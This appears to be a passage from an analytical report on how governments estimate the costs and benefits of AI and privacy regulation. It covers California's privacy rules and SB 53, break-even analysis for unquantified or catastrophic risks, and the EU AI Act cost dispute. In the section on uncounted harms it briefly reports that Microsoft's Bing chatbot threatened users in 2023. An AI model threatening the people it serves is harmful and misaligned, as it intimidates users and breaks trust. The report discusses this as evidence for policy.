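The estimated cost of the rule on automated decisions fell because the agency dropped duties. The final rule applies only when a business uses technology to replace or largely replace human judgement in a significant decision. The agency estimates that 5,233 firms, 10% of the total, will have to comply. It based that share on its own "knowledge and expertise", without citing a survey. If the true share is 20%, this part of the rule will cost about twice as much.

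The estimated cost of audits fell partly because the agency removed some paperwork, which it expected to cut the hours per audit by a quarter, and phased the duty in over three years. The agency also decided that it should have applied to all firms the 30% reduction in audit hours for those that already follow a recognised security framework, because existing law already requires reasonable security.

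That correction is the only change that improved the estimate without changing the rule. If no firm had received the 30% reduction before, the final audit cost without it would be $3.44 billion ÷ 0.7 = $4.9 billion, so the correction removed up to about $1.5 billion, or at most around 30% of the total fall. The share is probably lower, since some firms had already received the reduction. At least two-thirds of the fall came from asking firms to do less or to start later.

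Any later check of the forecast should use the $4.8 billion figure, which is for the rule that firms have to follow.

Even that forecast assumes that costs will fall by 52% in the second year and 81% by the tenth. Based on the reduction reported in May 2025, the first year would cost about $1.25 billion. If spending dropped by 52% in the second year and stayed at that level, the ten-year total would be about $6.6 billion, over a third more than forecast. The agency has therefore assumed that firms will learn to comply more cheaply, which environmental forecasts often failed to do.

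The forecast benefits are harder to believe. The agency narrowed and delayed its rules but raised its forecast of the benefits over ten years from $186 billion to $282 billion. These benefits come from preventing cybercrime and grow from $1 billion in 2028 to $111 billion in 2037, an average of almost 70% a year. The agency attributes the growth to the cumulative effect of the audits and risk assessments. The Chamber's analysts had accused it of overstating the savings in the earlier, lower forecast, and on this point their criticism looks fair. The $282 billion includes nothing from the rules on automated decisions, because the agency described their benefits only in words.

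The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* also compares the final rule with alternatives in a way that makes little sense. It estimates that the less demanding alternative would cost more than the rule ($7.8 billion against $4.8 billion) and that the more demanding one would bring smaller benefits ($186 billion against $282 billion). Officials seem to have updated the figures for the rule but not for the alternatives.

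### California's frontier AI law

SB 53, which California adopted in September 2025, requires developers of the largest AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. California requires an economic assessment when an agency writes a regulation with an impact above $50 million, but SB 53 is a statute that puts duties directly on developers. Analysts for the California Legislature estimated that the law would likely cost the state's justice department a few million dollars a year, a figure that excludes developers' spending.

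The office of Senator Wiener, the law's sponsor, said the bill "codifies" voluntary commitments by developers that already test their models and protect them from theft. If so, the business-as-usual share is high, and the law adds little cost and prevents little extra harm.

The law's value would then come mainly from keeping developers from dropping their commitments when competition gets tougher. Its cost and benefit should therefore be measured against a future in which firms do less testing, which makes both larger than if they were measured against today's practices.

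Legislators also reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and let developers keep risk assessments of internally used models out of public view, according to a later analysis for the California Legislature. A smaller penalty gives developers less reason to spend money on compliance. Low spending could therefore mean that developers neglected compliance, as it partly did with the American coke-oven standard. No one has published a measurement of what developers have spent.

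### How far a few cases go

The GDPR is the only one of these rules whose forecast can be compared with measured effects. That one case shows that officials don't always overestimate the cost of digital rules, but not how often they underestimate it. The same Berkeley consultancy worked on both California forecasts, and some of the same economists wrote them, so the forecasts aren't independent and any flaw in the consultancy's methods may appear in both.

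More useful evidence should arrive in 2028. By April of that year, businesses have to start telling the California agency how many risk assessments they have carried out for each kind of data use. The largest also have to complete their first cybersecurity audits by then. The agency can then compare real counts with its estimates of how many firms the rules affect. It will still need a survey to find out how many hours the work took.

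## How risks without a number are weighed

California's privacy agency described the benefits of its rules on automated decisions only in words. An assessment that does this can understate a risk even if everything in it is true. Suppose officials write that the hiring rule will cost €36 million a year and that fewer applicants will lose a job to a faulty program. A minister comparing the two has only one number, and can easily conclude that the rule is a net loss of €36 million a year.

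When the White House budget office revised its guidance for US agencies in 2023, it warned that an analysis missing some money values can be an inadequate summary of an option's net benefits, though it dropped a stronger sentence from its draft, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*. The government withdrew the revision in January 2025 and returned to its 2003 guidance. Nobody knows exactly how often these values are missing. Sinden (2019), in *The Problem of Unquantified Benefits*, notes that scholars have argued for decades about whether officials can put numbers on benefits but have largely ignored how often they do.

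### Costs in euros, benefits in words

The European Commission's assessment of the AI Act summarised the benefits of the preferred option in a table with four entries and no figures. It marked "Fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights" as "Not quantifiable", which a note defines as impossible to calculate. It marked higher trust as "Not directly quantifiable", meaning that it could in theory be calculated with much more data or many assumptions. In the next table, the Commission put the costs to developers at several thousand euros per application.

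The note reasonably gives the economic value of avoiding infringements of fundamental rights as an example of something impossible to calculate. But the same entry also covers safety, and governments have put money values on deaths and injuries for decades. *The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein, 2014) explains that if people will each pay $90 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, 100,000 of them would together pay $9 million to prevent one expected death. At the time, $9 million was the standard American value. For safety, officials lacked the data to forecast how many accidents AI would cause and how many the law would prevent, so "Not directly quantifiable" would have been the better label.

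The missing figures affected how officials compared the options. They wrote that applying the same duties to all AI systems would protect people best, but rejected this as not cost-effective because it would cost far more and bring little additional trust. They had no figure for the additional protection. They were probably right to reject the option, since most AI systems can't do much damage. But they also called their preferred option "cost effective" without a figure for the protection it would bring, so readers can't check either judgment.

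The European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviewed the draft twice, and both times it complained that the costs to small firms were unclear (*Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion*, 2021). It asked the department to explain what success would look like, but it did not ask for a figure for the benefits in either opinion.

Officials also left the indirect costs of the main requirements blank in the cost table, so it doesn't count the loss when a developer decides not to launch a useful product. The Commission proposed the law even without a figure for its benefits. A missing benefit figure does more damage when a government has few other reasons to act, or when somebody later quotes the costs alone.

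### Why harms go uncounted

Officials can't count accidents that nobody records, and some harms are much easier to record than others. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, give the example of bias in language models. Researchers can easily find openly hostile statements about a group of people and train a model not to make them. The same model may still associate different groups with different words and ideas, which is harder to measure. Officials who counted only what is easy to test would miss this subtler bias, which may matter more when software ranks job applicants.

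Insurers price risks for a living, but they may not be a good alternative source of risk estimates. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on estimating the risks of the most advanced AI, reports that even the newer methods for insuring against cyberattacks depend almost entirely on past losses.

A disaster that hasn't happened yet leaves no losses to study. The space shuttle Challenger made nine successful flights before it exploded on its tenth, and Casper and colleagues note that the successes made engineers more willing to neglect safety warnings. *Breaking Bad?* (Farber 2014) lists disasters that American agencies failed to anticipate, including blowouts on deep-water oil rigs. An agency that approves similar projects for years without a problem may start to treat a small risk as no risk.

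Officials can sometimes predict a harm without having observed it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written to advise the state, points out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know it would do extensive harm. Physics makes that prediction reliable, but nobody has an equally reliable theory of what an advanced AI system will do.

Some people who could describe a harm never respond to consultations. The Commission received 130 replies from organisations and individuals when it asked for comments on its early outline of the AI Act. Of these, 83 came from companies or business associations, 15 from NGOs, five from consumer organisations and seven from EU citizens. A rejected job applicant usually doesn't know that software made the decision, or that the Commission is asking for comments on such software. Casper and colleagues add that AI researchers come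 mostly from a few countries, so they are likely to overlook harms elsewhere, such as caste discrimination in India.

The people who do comment rarely write much. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 comments on 40 US federal consultations about AI. They excluded 10,452 as too short to contain much substance, including 8,327 from individuals. This was reasonable for a study of cited evidence, but officials who look for evidence this way would skip most of what ordinary people told them.

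Developers have much of the remaining evidence. According to the California report, the leading AI companies have the fullest information about what their models can do and what risks they pose. They can keep a risk out of an assessment without lying, by not publishing it. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users. Casper and colleagues write that the company fixed the problem, but complain that it never published a report on the technical and management decisions behind the incident. They also quote legal advice that warns companies against writing down dangers, because a document showing that a company knew about a danger can lose it a lawsuit. If engineers follow that advice, even an honest answer to a consultation will leave out the risk.

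Some developers publish unwelcome findings. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had added stronger safeguards to a new model because it couldn't rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. But companies choose what to report, and officials have no way of knowing what has been left out.

Tran and colleagues excluded some further comments, such as copies of the same letter from mass campaigns, and analysed the sources cited in the remaining 2,664. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than others, while universities, public authorities and civil society groups cited more research and law. They conclude that firms don't seem to capture AI policy by flooding officials with technical evidence, at least through public comments alone. Firms may still have had as much to tell as others, because citation counts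 miss unpublished test results, including any that companies didn't mention.

### Break-even analysis

Officials who can't estimate a benefit can still work out how large it would have to be. This is called break-even analysis. Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews federal rules from 2009 to 2012, recommends it whenever officials can't put a number on the benefits. For a rule against a single kind of disaster, the rule pays if

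p × r × L ≥ C

where *p* is the yearly chance of the disaster without the rule, *r* is the share of that chance that the rule removes, *L* is the loss if the disaster happens and *C* is the yearly cost of the rule. The left side is the average loss that the rule prevents each year. This is the usual way to measure risk. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring the risk of AI systems, also defines risk as the expected amount of harm.

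Suppose, with invented numbers, that power companies use AI software to balance the electricity grid, and that a fault in it could cause a blackout costing €20 billion. A rule requiring outside tests would cost €40 million a year and prevent one in five of these blackouts. The rule pays if

p × 0.2 × €20 billion ≥ €40 million

so *p* has to be at least 1%, or one blackout a century. The table shows what happens if the true chance is ten times lower or higher.

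| Yearly chance of a blackout | Average loss prevented per year | Net benefit per year | Chance of ten years without a blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | €4 million | −€36 million | 99% |
| 1% | €40 million | 0 | 90% |
| 10% | €400 million | €360 million | 35% |

If every engineer the officials ask puts the chance between 2% and 8%, the rule is worth adopting and nobody needs a more exact figure. If they all put it below 0.5%, the rule isn't worth adopting. If their answers range from 0.1% to 10%, the officials can't decide from the calculation alone, but they now know they should find out whether the chance is above 1%.

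The last column shows why waiting for experience may not help. Ten years without a blackout are likely whether the yearly chance is 0.1% or 1%, and would happen about a third of the time even at 10%. To be 95% sure from experience alone that the yearly chance is below 1%, officials would need about 300 years without a blackout.

Exaggerated costs have a limited effect on this kind of decision. If firms persuade officials that the tests cost 73% more than they do, the break-even chance rises from 1% to 1.73%. This changes the decision only if the true chance lies between those two figures, and the engineers' estimates of it differ by a factor of 100. For rare disasters, officials may therefore make a bigger mistake by ignoring or misjudging the risk than by believing the industry's cost figures. They also depend on firms for *r*, because developers know best how many faults a test would catch.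 If the tests would prevent only one blackout in 20, the break-even chance is 4%.

For common harms, officials can ask how many cases a rule has to prevent to justify its cost. If an unfair rejection costs an applicant €3,000 on average, the €36 million hiring rule covers its cost if it prevents 12,000 of them a year. With 2,000 systems on the market, that is six a year per system. Nobody knows how many the rule would prevent, but testing a sample of the systems would show whether six is plausible. The €3,000 leaves out the insult of being treated unfairly, so if the rule is worth its cost at that figure, it would still be worth it with the insult counted.

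### What the formula can't settle

When a quantity is missing, Sunstein suggests that officials look for a lower or upper limit, or borrow a value from a similar case. If they can do neither, he says they should state what information is missing and under what conditions the rule would be justified.

Farber doubts that the limits are reliable, because officials use break-even analysis when they know too little for a proper estimate, and they may also know too little for a trustworthy range. He also warns that the method's simplicity can make officials overconfident. The dollar values can be as doubtful as the probabilities. For rules on rape in prisons, American officials valued preventing a forcible rape at $310,000 or $480,000. Farber points out that this implies people would accept an extra one in a hundred chance of rape each year for about $4,000 more in pay, and he sees no particular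 reason to believe it.

Officials can also go wrong by looking only at the most likely outcome. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a rule costs €40 million a year and would prevent all the harm from some technology. There is a 95% chance that the harm is €10 million a year and a 5% chance that it is €2 billion. The harm is probably much smaller than the cost, so an official might reject the rule. But the average harm is

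0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 2,000 = €109.5 million

a year, almost three times the cost.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes how shipping regulators decided how much benefit should justify the risk of one death by borrowing the ratio from aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record. Borrowing a ratio this way is difficult for AI because its potential benefits may not be comparable to those of any other industry. The paper also finds that few regulators in any field seem to have used systematic cost-benefit analysis to decide how much risk to accept.

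*Dark Speculation* proposes estimating the risk of disasters that haven't happened by writing detailed stories of possible catastrophes and having insurance underwriters judge how likely and costly each would be. The underwriters might get better at some of these estimates with practice, but they would get no feedback on the disasters that matter most, because those almost never happen.

Revesz (2014), in *Quantifying Regulatory Benefits*, welcomes break-even analysis as long as it doesn't divert attention and money from measuring benefits. That is a real danger, since a break-even figure takes an afternoon to work out, while a study of how often hiring software rejects the wrong people could take years.

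### Very large losses

When the possible loss is enormous, almost any rule passes a break-even test. Suppose a disaster would kill all eight billion people on Earth and officials value each life at €9 million, for a total loss of €72 quadrillion. A rule that costs €40 million a year and removes a fifth of the risk breaks even if the yearly chance of disaster is about one in 360 million. The rule therefore passes if the chance is one in a million but fails if it is one in a billion, and people who disagree about which figure is right cannot produce evidence to settle it.

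The same arithmetic can also support the opposite conclusion. At the break-even point, the rule lowers the yearly chance of disaster by a fifth of one in 360 million, or one in 1.8 billion. If the rule also raised that chance by the same amount, for example by pushing research to less careful companies, that would cancel its whole benefit. This is the most serious objection to speculative figures. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted by Casper and colleagues, go further and argue that estimating the probability of catastrophe from highly capable AI isn't meaningful, because there is no past data to check such estimates against.

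Governments still have to decide. A government that rejects the blackout rule is acting as if the yearly chance were below 1%, even if nobody writes that down. Writing it down at least lets engineers dispute it.

Estimates of a rule's cost can be speculative too. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes McGinnis, who sees "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI now for risks to human existence, because regulation would slow progress that brings extraordinary benefits. If the blackout rule also delayed useful software worth €1 billion a year, its cost would be €1.04 billion and the break-even chance would rise from 1% to 26%. Most of that cost would be lost benefits, which are about as hard to estimate as the risk, and firms would probably supply that estimate as well.

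Under the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments shouldn't use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against irreversible damage. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Sunstein also favours cost-effectiveness analysis (finding the cheapest way to reach a goal) over cost-benefit analysis for catastrophic risks. This avoids putting a price on the catastrophe, but it doesn't tell officials how much safety to aim for.

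Cost-benefit analysis can show that a risk is worth taking, but not that it is negligible. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* makes this point when discussing whether an American particle collider could cause a global disaster.

### When officials overstate the benefits

Supporters of a rule can misuse unquantified benefits too. In 2014 the US Department of Transportation required rear-view cameras in new cars, though it expected the rule to cost $546 million to $620 million and bring quantifiable benefits of $265 million to $396 million. Sunstein reports that it did so because of benefits it couldn't quantify. Many victims of reversing cars are small children, sometimes run over by their own parents, and cameras also make parking easier.

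Using the middle of each range, the rule breaks even if its benefits are worth about 1.8 times the department's figure. If those benefits consisted entirely of lives saved, the department would have to value each life at almost $16 million instead of $9 million. Many people would accept that for a child killed by its own parent. But an official can say that almost any rule has a benefit too precious to measure. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) describes one answer, that weighing such benefits is basically a value judgement for the president and presidential appointees. A break-even figure at least shows how much the unmeasured benefits would have to be worth to cover the rule's remaining costs.

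Numerical estimates of benefits can also be too high. Morgenstern found a slight tendency to overestimate the benefits of American rules, sometimes because firms didn't fully comply. The California privacy agency raised its benefit forecast by $96 billion while weakening its rules. Supporters can overestimate the chance of harm, the share a rule would prevent and the size of the loss, and these errors compound as they did in the cost estimate for the hiring rule. Farber notes that people tend to notice evidence for what they already believe, whether they favour regulation or distrust it.

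### How much evidence should come first

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models, and said that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress who opposed the bill had written that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. The same year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers called for evidence-based AI policy and argued that the evidence for a risk should meet a high standard before governments make major policy commitments.

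People who want evidence before regulation have good reason to worry that a government acting on a guess may burden useful products and still miss the real danger. They also want officials to look at marginal risk, meaning the harm AI adds to a baseline of what people could already do with, for example, a search engine. If someone could find the same dangerous instructions in a library, a rule on chatbots would prevent little harm.

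Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is biased, for many of the same reasons that harms go uncounted. Companies decide what to publish, and they fund or employ many of the researchers, so a high standard of evidence favours the firms that hold the evidence. Casper and colleagues compare today's calls for more research with those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. They quote S. J. Green, who once headed research at BAT, the company that lobbied for EU impact assessments. After leaving, he wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

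Casper and colleagues also object that five of the 17 researchers in Bommasani's group, including a vice-president of Meta, had for-profit ties to the industry that the article didn't disclose. Those ties are a good reason to read the article carefully, but they don't make its argument wrong. Casper and colleagues also warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as part of one camp.

The two groups disagree less than this suggests. Casper and colleagues distinguish rules on what developers may do with their systems, such as a ban on releasing a model, from rules on how developers work, such as a duty to register models or report incidents. They accept that limited knowledge can justify postponing a ban. But they think it is a reason to adopt reporting duties sooner, because these produce the missing evidence, and they list 15 such measures. Bommasani's group also called for a registry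 and incident reporting, though Casper and colleagues complain that it gave regulators no particular role in either. The California report also recommends public transparency, access for outside researchers and a system for reporting harm.

The blackout example shows what better evidence is worth. Suppose officials think there is a 90% chance that the yearly risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 10%. The average risk is 1.09%, which gives the testing rule an expected net benefit of €3.6 million a year. If officials could first find out which figure is right, they would drop the rule if the risk were 0.1%, because it would then cost €36 million a year more than it saved. Since there is a 90% chance of that, finding out first would save an average of €32.4 million a year, nine times the expected net benefit of adopting the rule without knowing the true risk.

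This would work only if reporting revealed the answer, and years without a blackout reveal very little. Near misses happen more often, so officials could learn far more if operators had to report faults they caught in time than they could from a record of disasters.

Casper and colleagues say the downside of a registration duty is mostly some unnecessary paperwork, which they call practically negligible next to the risks. That may be true of registration, but it is much less true of the independent risk assessments on their list. California expects its cybersecurity audits, which also regulate how firms work, to cost $3.44 billion over ten years. Casper and colleagues answer that the biggest developers have already promised to do much of this, but if those developers keep their promises, requiring the assessments will produce little new evidence from them. In the blackout example, a reporting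 duty that revealed the true risk would be well worth €10 million a year, but not €50 million.

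## The EU's 2021 assessment of the AI Act

In April 2021 the European Commission estimated that the main duties in its proposed AI Act would cost developers €100 million to €500 million in 2025. That July the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, put the cost at €31 billion over five years. Both estimates started from the same consultancy study and differed mostly in which systems and costs they counted.

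The Act's main duties apply to high-risk AI systems, those used for listed sensitive purposes, such as ranking job applicants, or as safety components of certain products. Their developers must use suitable training data, keep records, inform users, make human oversight possible, and ensure the system is accurate and robust.

### What the consultation supplied

The Commission asked for comments on a white paper about AI between February and June 2020, and 1,215 people and organisations replied.

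| Respondents | Replies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 406 | 33% |
| Companies and business associations | 352 | 29% |
| NGOs, consumer organisations and trade unions | 160 | 13% |
| Universities and research institutes | 152 | 13% |
| Public authorities | 73 | 6% |
| Others | 72 | 6% |

Business supplied a much larger share of the replies to the outline of the law that summer, and 89 of the 130 respondents had already answered the first consultation.

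Neither round produced much evidence on costs. The questionnaire had no questions about them. Analysts working for the Commission also read respondents' 408 position papers, and compliance costs were among the three main topics in only 46. Even among business papers, the share was only 17%. Officials learned from the consultation which dangers worried people and what kind of law they wanted, but not how many hours a developer needs to document a system.

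Industry input may have affected the design of the law, which determines the costs. In the summer round of consultation, more than half of those who commented on enforcement wanted developers to assess their own high-risk systems before release and authorities to check afterwards. Business associations especially favoured this. The Commission proposed a similar system, with outside checks for only a minority of high-risk systems. But officials had another reason to choose this approach, because few outside bodies were equipped to certify AI.

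### The study behind the figures

The Commission hired CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone to estimate the costs. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) listed the tasks each duty would create, such as checking data or holding a meeting. They took the time for each task from standard German government tables and priced it at €32 an hour, the average for the EU's information and communication sector.

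The EU's 2021 assessment used an imaginary average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. The Commission's annex supports that figure with links to pages about AI prices on three commercial websites.

| Duty | Cost per system in the study | What the Commission did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 | Counted it |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 | Counted it |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Counted it |
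| Human oversight | €7,764 | Listed it separately, as a cost to users |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | Left it out |
| Total | €29,277 | €10,780 counted |

The total is 17.2% of the cost of developing the system. It includes €10,977 for 343 hours of work. The rest pays for a fifth of an additional employee's time, external security tests and some extra data.

Renda and colleagues presented their estimates to companies and other experts at a workshop and sent out a questionnaire to check their assumptions. In a separate workshop on certification, most participants said that €32 an hour was too low for AI experts. The Commission kept the rate because the critics worked in richer countries and the estimate was for the whole EU. That is a fair point about geography, but €32 is an average for everyone in the sector, and someone who can test a model for discrimination probably earns more.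 Doubling the rate would raise the total to about €53,000 per system, or 31% of the development cost.

Renda and colleagues also left out the income that companies would lose while waiting for certification, and fees for outside lawyers and consultants, which they thought varied too much between companies.

### From €29,277 to €6,000–7,000

Officials left out the cost of robustness and accuracy because a company that sells AI has to make sure its product works anyway. They moved human oversight to a separate line because users pay for it. That left €10,780. Finally, they subtracted the business-as-usual share, which Renda and colleagues put at about 36% by 2025:

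€10,780 × (1 − 0.3637) = €6,859

The Commission rounded this to €6,000–7,000.

The last step probably subtracts some existing practice twice. Renda and colleagues calculated the 36% for all five duties together, and 36% of €29,277 is €10,648, nearly the same as the €10,733 that officials had already removed for robustness and accuracy. If developers already do all of that work, it accounts for the whole 36%, and officials should have left the other three duties at €10,780. By subtracting 36% from those duties too, they assumed that developers would do half of all the work without the law. In the study, half is the most any sector can save, and only IT, finance and some technical and scientific sectors reach it by 2025. Without the second subtraction, the cost to developers is 57% higher.

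The Commission argued that developers of high-risk systems would take more care than average because the public is suspicious of them. This could justify a larger business-as-usual share, but nobody had measured it.

The 36% figure is mostly based on assumptions. Renda and colleagues assumed that IT companies could avoid at most half of the costs, and that other sectors could avoid less, in proportion to how much data they use. This gave an average of about 9% in 2020. They reached 36% for 2025 by assuming that the other sectors would quickly catch up with IT. But a bank can use a lot of data without testing its software for discrimination, so data use isn't a good measure of how much of the work firms already do.

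Human oversight may be the largest cost, but the Commission left it out of its totals. It estimated that oversight would take each user about a tenth of an employee's time, or €5,000–8,000 a year. If 100 employers buy the same hiring program, together they would spend €500,000–800,000 a year on oversight, while the developer spends €6,000–7,000 once. Many employers already have someone who reads applications, so much of this may not be a new cost, but the Commission didn't estimate how much.

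The Commission estimated that verification would cost €3,000–7,500 per system. This covers one to two and a half days for a notified body, an outside organisation that a government has approved to certify products, to review the system's documents. Renda and colleagues estimated that a full outside examination, with tests and an audit, would cost €16,800–23,000. The Commission's figure is lower because it covers only the document review, and the Commission priced the audit of the company's quality system separately. Most high-risk systems wouldn't need any outside check.

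To estimate the total cost across the EU, the Commission took its highest forecast of AI investment in 2025, €65 billion, and calculated that complying would cost about €3 billion if the duties applied to all AI. It then assumed that they would apply to "no more than 5% to 15%" of systems, which gave the range of €100 million to €500 million. Its only stated reason was that the high-risk category was meant for exceptional circumstances. When officials drew up the list of high-risk purposes, they had screened 132 AI uses collected by the standards body ISO. The share of those uses that ended up on the list would have given a rough estimate of the share of systems affected, though some uses are much more common than others. If the true share were 30%, the cost would be about €900 million.

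### The quality management system

The Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and correcting their products. Renda and colleagues relied on industry most directly when estimating the cost of this requirement. They got their figures from Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips, who described a firm of 100 employees bringing one medical device to market. They then showed his figures to workshop participants, and six of the 11 who answered a short survey called them the most realistic.

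| One-off cost for a firm without a quality system | Amount |
|---|---|
| Setting up the system, training staff and documenting it | €84,900–164,900 |
| Outside audit of the system | €32,550–65,100 |
| Setting up and auditing an information security system | €62,550 |
| Documents and outside review for the first product | €13,000–37,500 |
| Total | €193,000–330,050 |

The firm would then pay €71,400 a year, of which €62,400 is for one full-time employee and €9,000 for a yearly audit.

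The Commission counted an audit fee of €1,000–2,000 a day but nothing for setting up or running the quality management system being audited. It argued that makers of regulated products already have such a system because product safety law requires it, and that companies selling controversial AI, such as face recognition in public places, would have one or introduce it to reassure customers. It concluded that including the cost would be "misleading" for an average company.

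This is convincing for a maker of medical devices, but much less so for a start-up that sells hiring software. Renda and colleagues thought small firms were less likely to have a quality system already. By their formula, a firm of ten people without one would spend €177,000–252,000 on one in the first year. The Commission described €6,000–7,000 as small next to the €174,000 of value that an average small or medium-sized firm adds in a year. Readers would have come to a different conclusion if that comparison had included the cost of the quality system.

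Cobbaert's total is too high for that start-up, though. Under the proposal, a developer of hiring software could check its own compliance, so it wouldn't need the outside audits. Renda and colleagues included the information security system because they expected it to become best practice. Without the audits, the security system and the product documents, the start-up would pay €84,900–164,900, plus €62,400 a year if it needed a full-time employee for the task.

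Even a small number of firms without a quality system would affect the total. The study's figures imply about 39,000 new high-risk systems in the EU in 2025, if a tenth of all systems are high-risk. If each developer makes two of them and one developer in ten has no quality system, about 1,950 firms would pay €165 million to €321 million to set one up, and another €122 million a year to run it. This is about as much as the Commission's whole estimate for the other duties. Officials treated the business-as-usual share as 100% because most firms had a quality system, but they should have multiplied the cost by the share of firms that didn't.

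### What the Regulatory Scrutiny Board asked for

The European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board gave the first draft of the assessment a negative opinion in December 2020. It complained that the draft didn't explain how the law would fit with planned rules on liability, and that it described the legal form of the options but not what they contained. The Board also wanted a firm justification for banning four practices and a clear account of the size of the costs for the systems the law would regulate.

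The Board also told the department to give a more balanced account of the views that small firms and relevant minorities gave in the consultation. In response, the department broke down the answers by type of respondent. The breakdown shows, for example, that 54.6% of business respondents wanted to limit new duties to high-risk systems, compared with 42.5% of all respondents.

In a positive opinion dated 22 March 2021, the Board still found that the second draft neither justified its cost figures clearly nor showed where they came from. It asked officials to explain where and why their figures differed from those in the support study. The officials added an explanation to the annex, so outsiders can now follow the steps from €29,277 to €6,000–7,000.

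The Board got officials to state their assumptions but not to test them. The draft's cost tables, which the Board attached to its opinion, contain the same amounts as the published assessment. The Commission published its proposal 30 days after the opinion, which left little time for new research on costs.

### The €31 billion dispute

In July 2021, the Center for Data Innovation published Mueller's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, which estimated that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. According to Tech Monitor, the Center is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a "pro-industry US think tank".

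CEPS replied in September with *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), in which it supposed that the Center had multiplied the 17% cost rate by all AI investment between 2021 and 2025. The arithmetic supports this, since the study's higher forecast of EU investment in those years adds up to €182 billion, and 17.2% of that is €31.3 billion.

CEPS objected that the main duties apply only to high-risk systems, which it had assumed were 10% of the total, and that firms already meet some of them. The table shows the recalculated cost under each assumption, using the study's higher investment forecast unless stated otherwise.

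| Assumption | 2021–2025, € billion | 2025 alone, € billion |
|---|---|---|
| All AI systems, full cost | 31.3 | 11.4 |
| All AI systems, minus business as usual | 24.2 | 7.3 |
| 35% of systems, minus business as usual | 8.5 | 2.5 |
| 10% of systems, full cost | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| 10% of systems, minus business as usual | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| The same, with an outside examination of every system | 4.4 | 1.5 |
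| The same as 10% minus business as usual, with the lower investment forecast | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 10% of systems at the Commission's €6,859 each | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The cost estimate depends most on the share of systems assumed to be high-risk. Assuming that 10% of systems are high-risk, rather than all of them, divides the cost by ten, while subtracting business-as-usual costs reduces the five-year total by only 23%. Using the Commission's cost per system instead of the study's reduces it by about another two-thirds.

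CEPS was clearly right about the €31 billion figure, which assumes that the proposal's main duties apply to all AI systems. They never did. The Center also argued that about 35% of the economy was in high-risk sectors, such as education, finance and health. But the law lists only particular uses within these sectors. In education, for example, it covers software that grades students or decides who gets a place, but not software that plans the timetable. The estimate in the 35% row is therefore still far too high, unless most AI in those sectors is put to one of the listed uses.

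CEPS also had an interest in the dispute, because it was defending a study the Commission had paid for. Its reply highlighted the cost of meeting the requirements but not the cost of certification, which roughly doubles the study's total for 2025, from €0.7 billion to €1.5 billion. The study had assumed that every high-risk system would need an outside examination, but under the proposal most wouldn't, so the lower figure is probably closer to the actual cost.

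CEPS's criticism was weaker on small firms. The Center's press release, Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, said that a typical small or medium-sized firm would face compliance costs of up to €400,000 for a high-risk system. CEPS called this too high and suggested that Mueller had simply added €330,000 and €71,400. But the study itself adds these costs, giving a first-year total of €401,450. Mueller was wrong to call this typical, because it is the upper estimate for a firm with 100 employees, no quality system and a product that needs outside certification.

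The two sides also disagreed about whether to count quality systems. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller says his figure includes them, while Commission staff say including them would be misleading. Mueller's account could be true of the €400,000, but the €31 billion can be explained without quality systems, since 17.2% of investment already gives that total.

The five-year totals can't be checked against what firms spent, because the high-risk duties didn't apply in any of those years. The EU has since delayed them.

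### Who repeated the figures, and who revised them

Mueller attributed the 17% and the €400,000 to the Commission's impact assessment, although both come from the support study. Others copied the mistake. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, describes the €400,000 as "based on the EU's impact assessment" in *The Potential Impact of the European Commission’s Proposed AI Act on SMEs*. Readers would think officials had predicted a cost that they had in fact deliberately left out.

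In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, a short analysis from August 2021, Haataja and Bryson look at the costs to individual organisations. They criticise both the Commission's figures and those of the Center, which they call a "high-profile US lobbyist". They stress that the assessment and the support study are separate sources, because the Commission excluded some categories of cost, and say the Center seems to have missed this.

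*An analysis of the cost of compliance with the AI Act* (2022), by the consultancy Intellera, applies the method of Renda and colleagues to small and medium-sized firms, then repeats the calculation with spending on research and development in place of the value of the AI market. The second calculation tests a weakness in the method, which estimates the number of systems by dividing the size of the AI market by the €170,000 cost of developing one. If a company spends €170,000 on a hiring program and sells it to 100 employers for €17,000 each, the market grows by €1.7 million and the method counts ten systems, although the developer has only one to document. The method therefore overestimates the number of systems when products sell well, which offsets some of the costs that the Commission left out.

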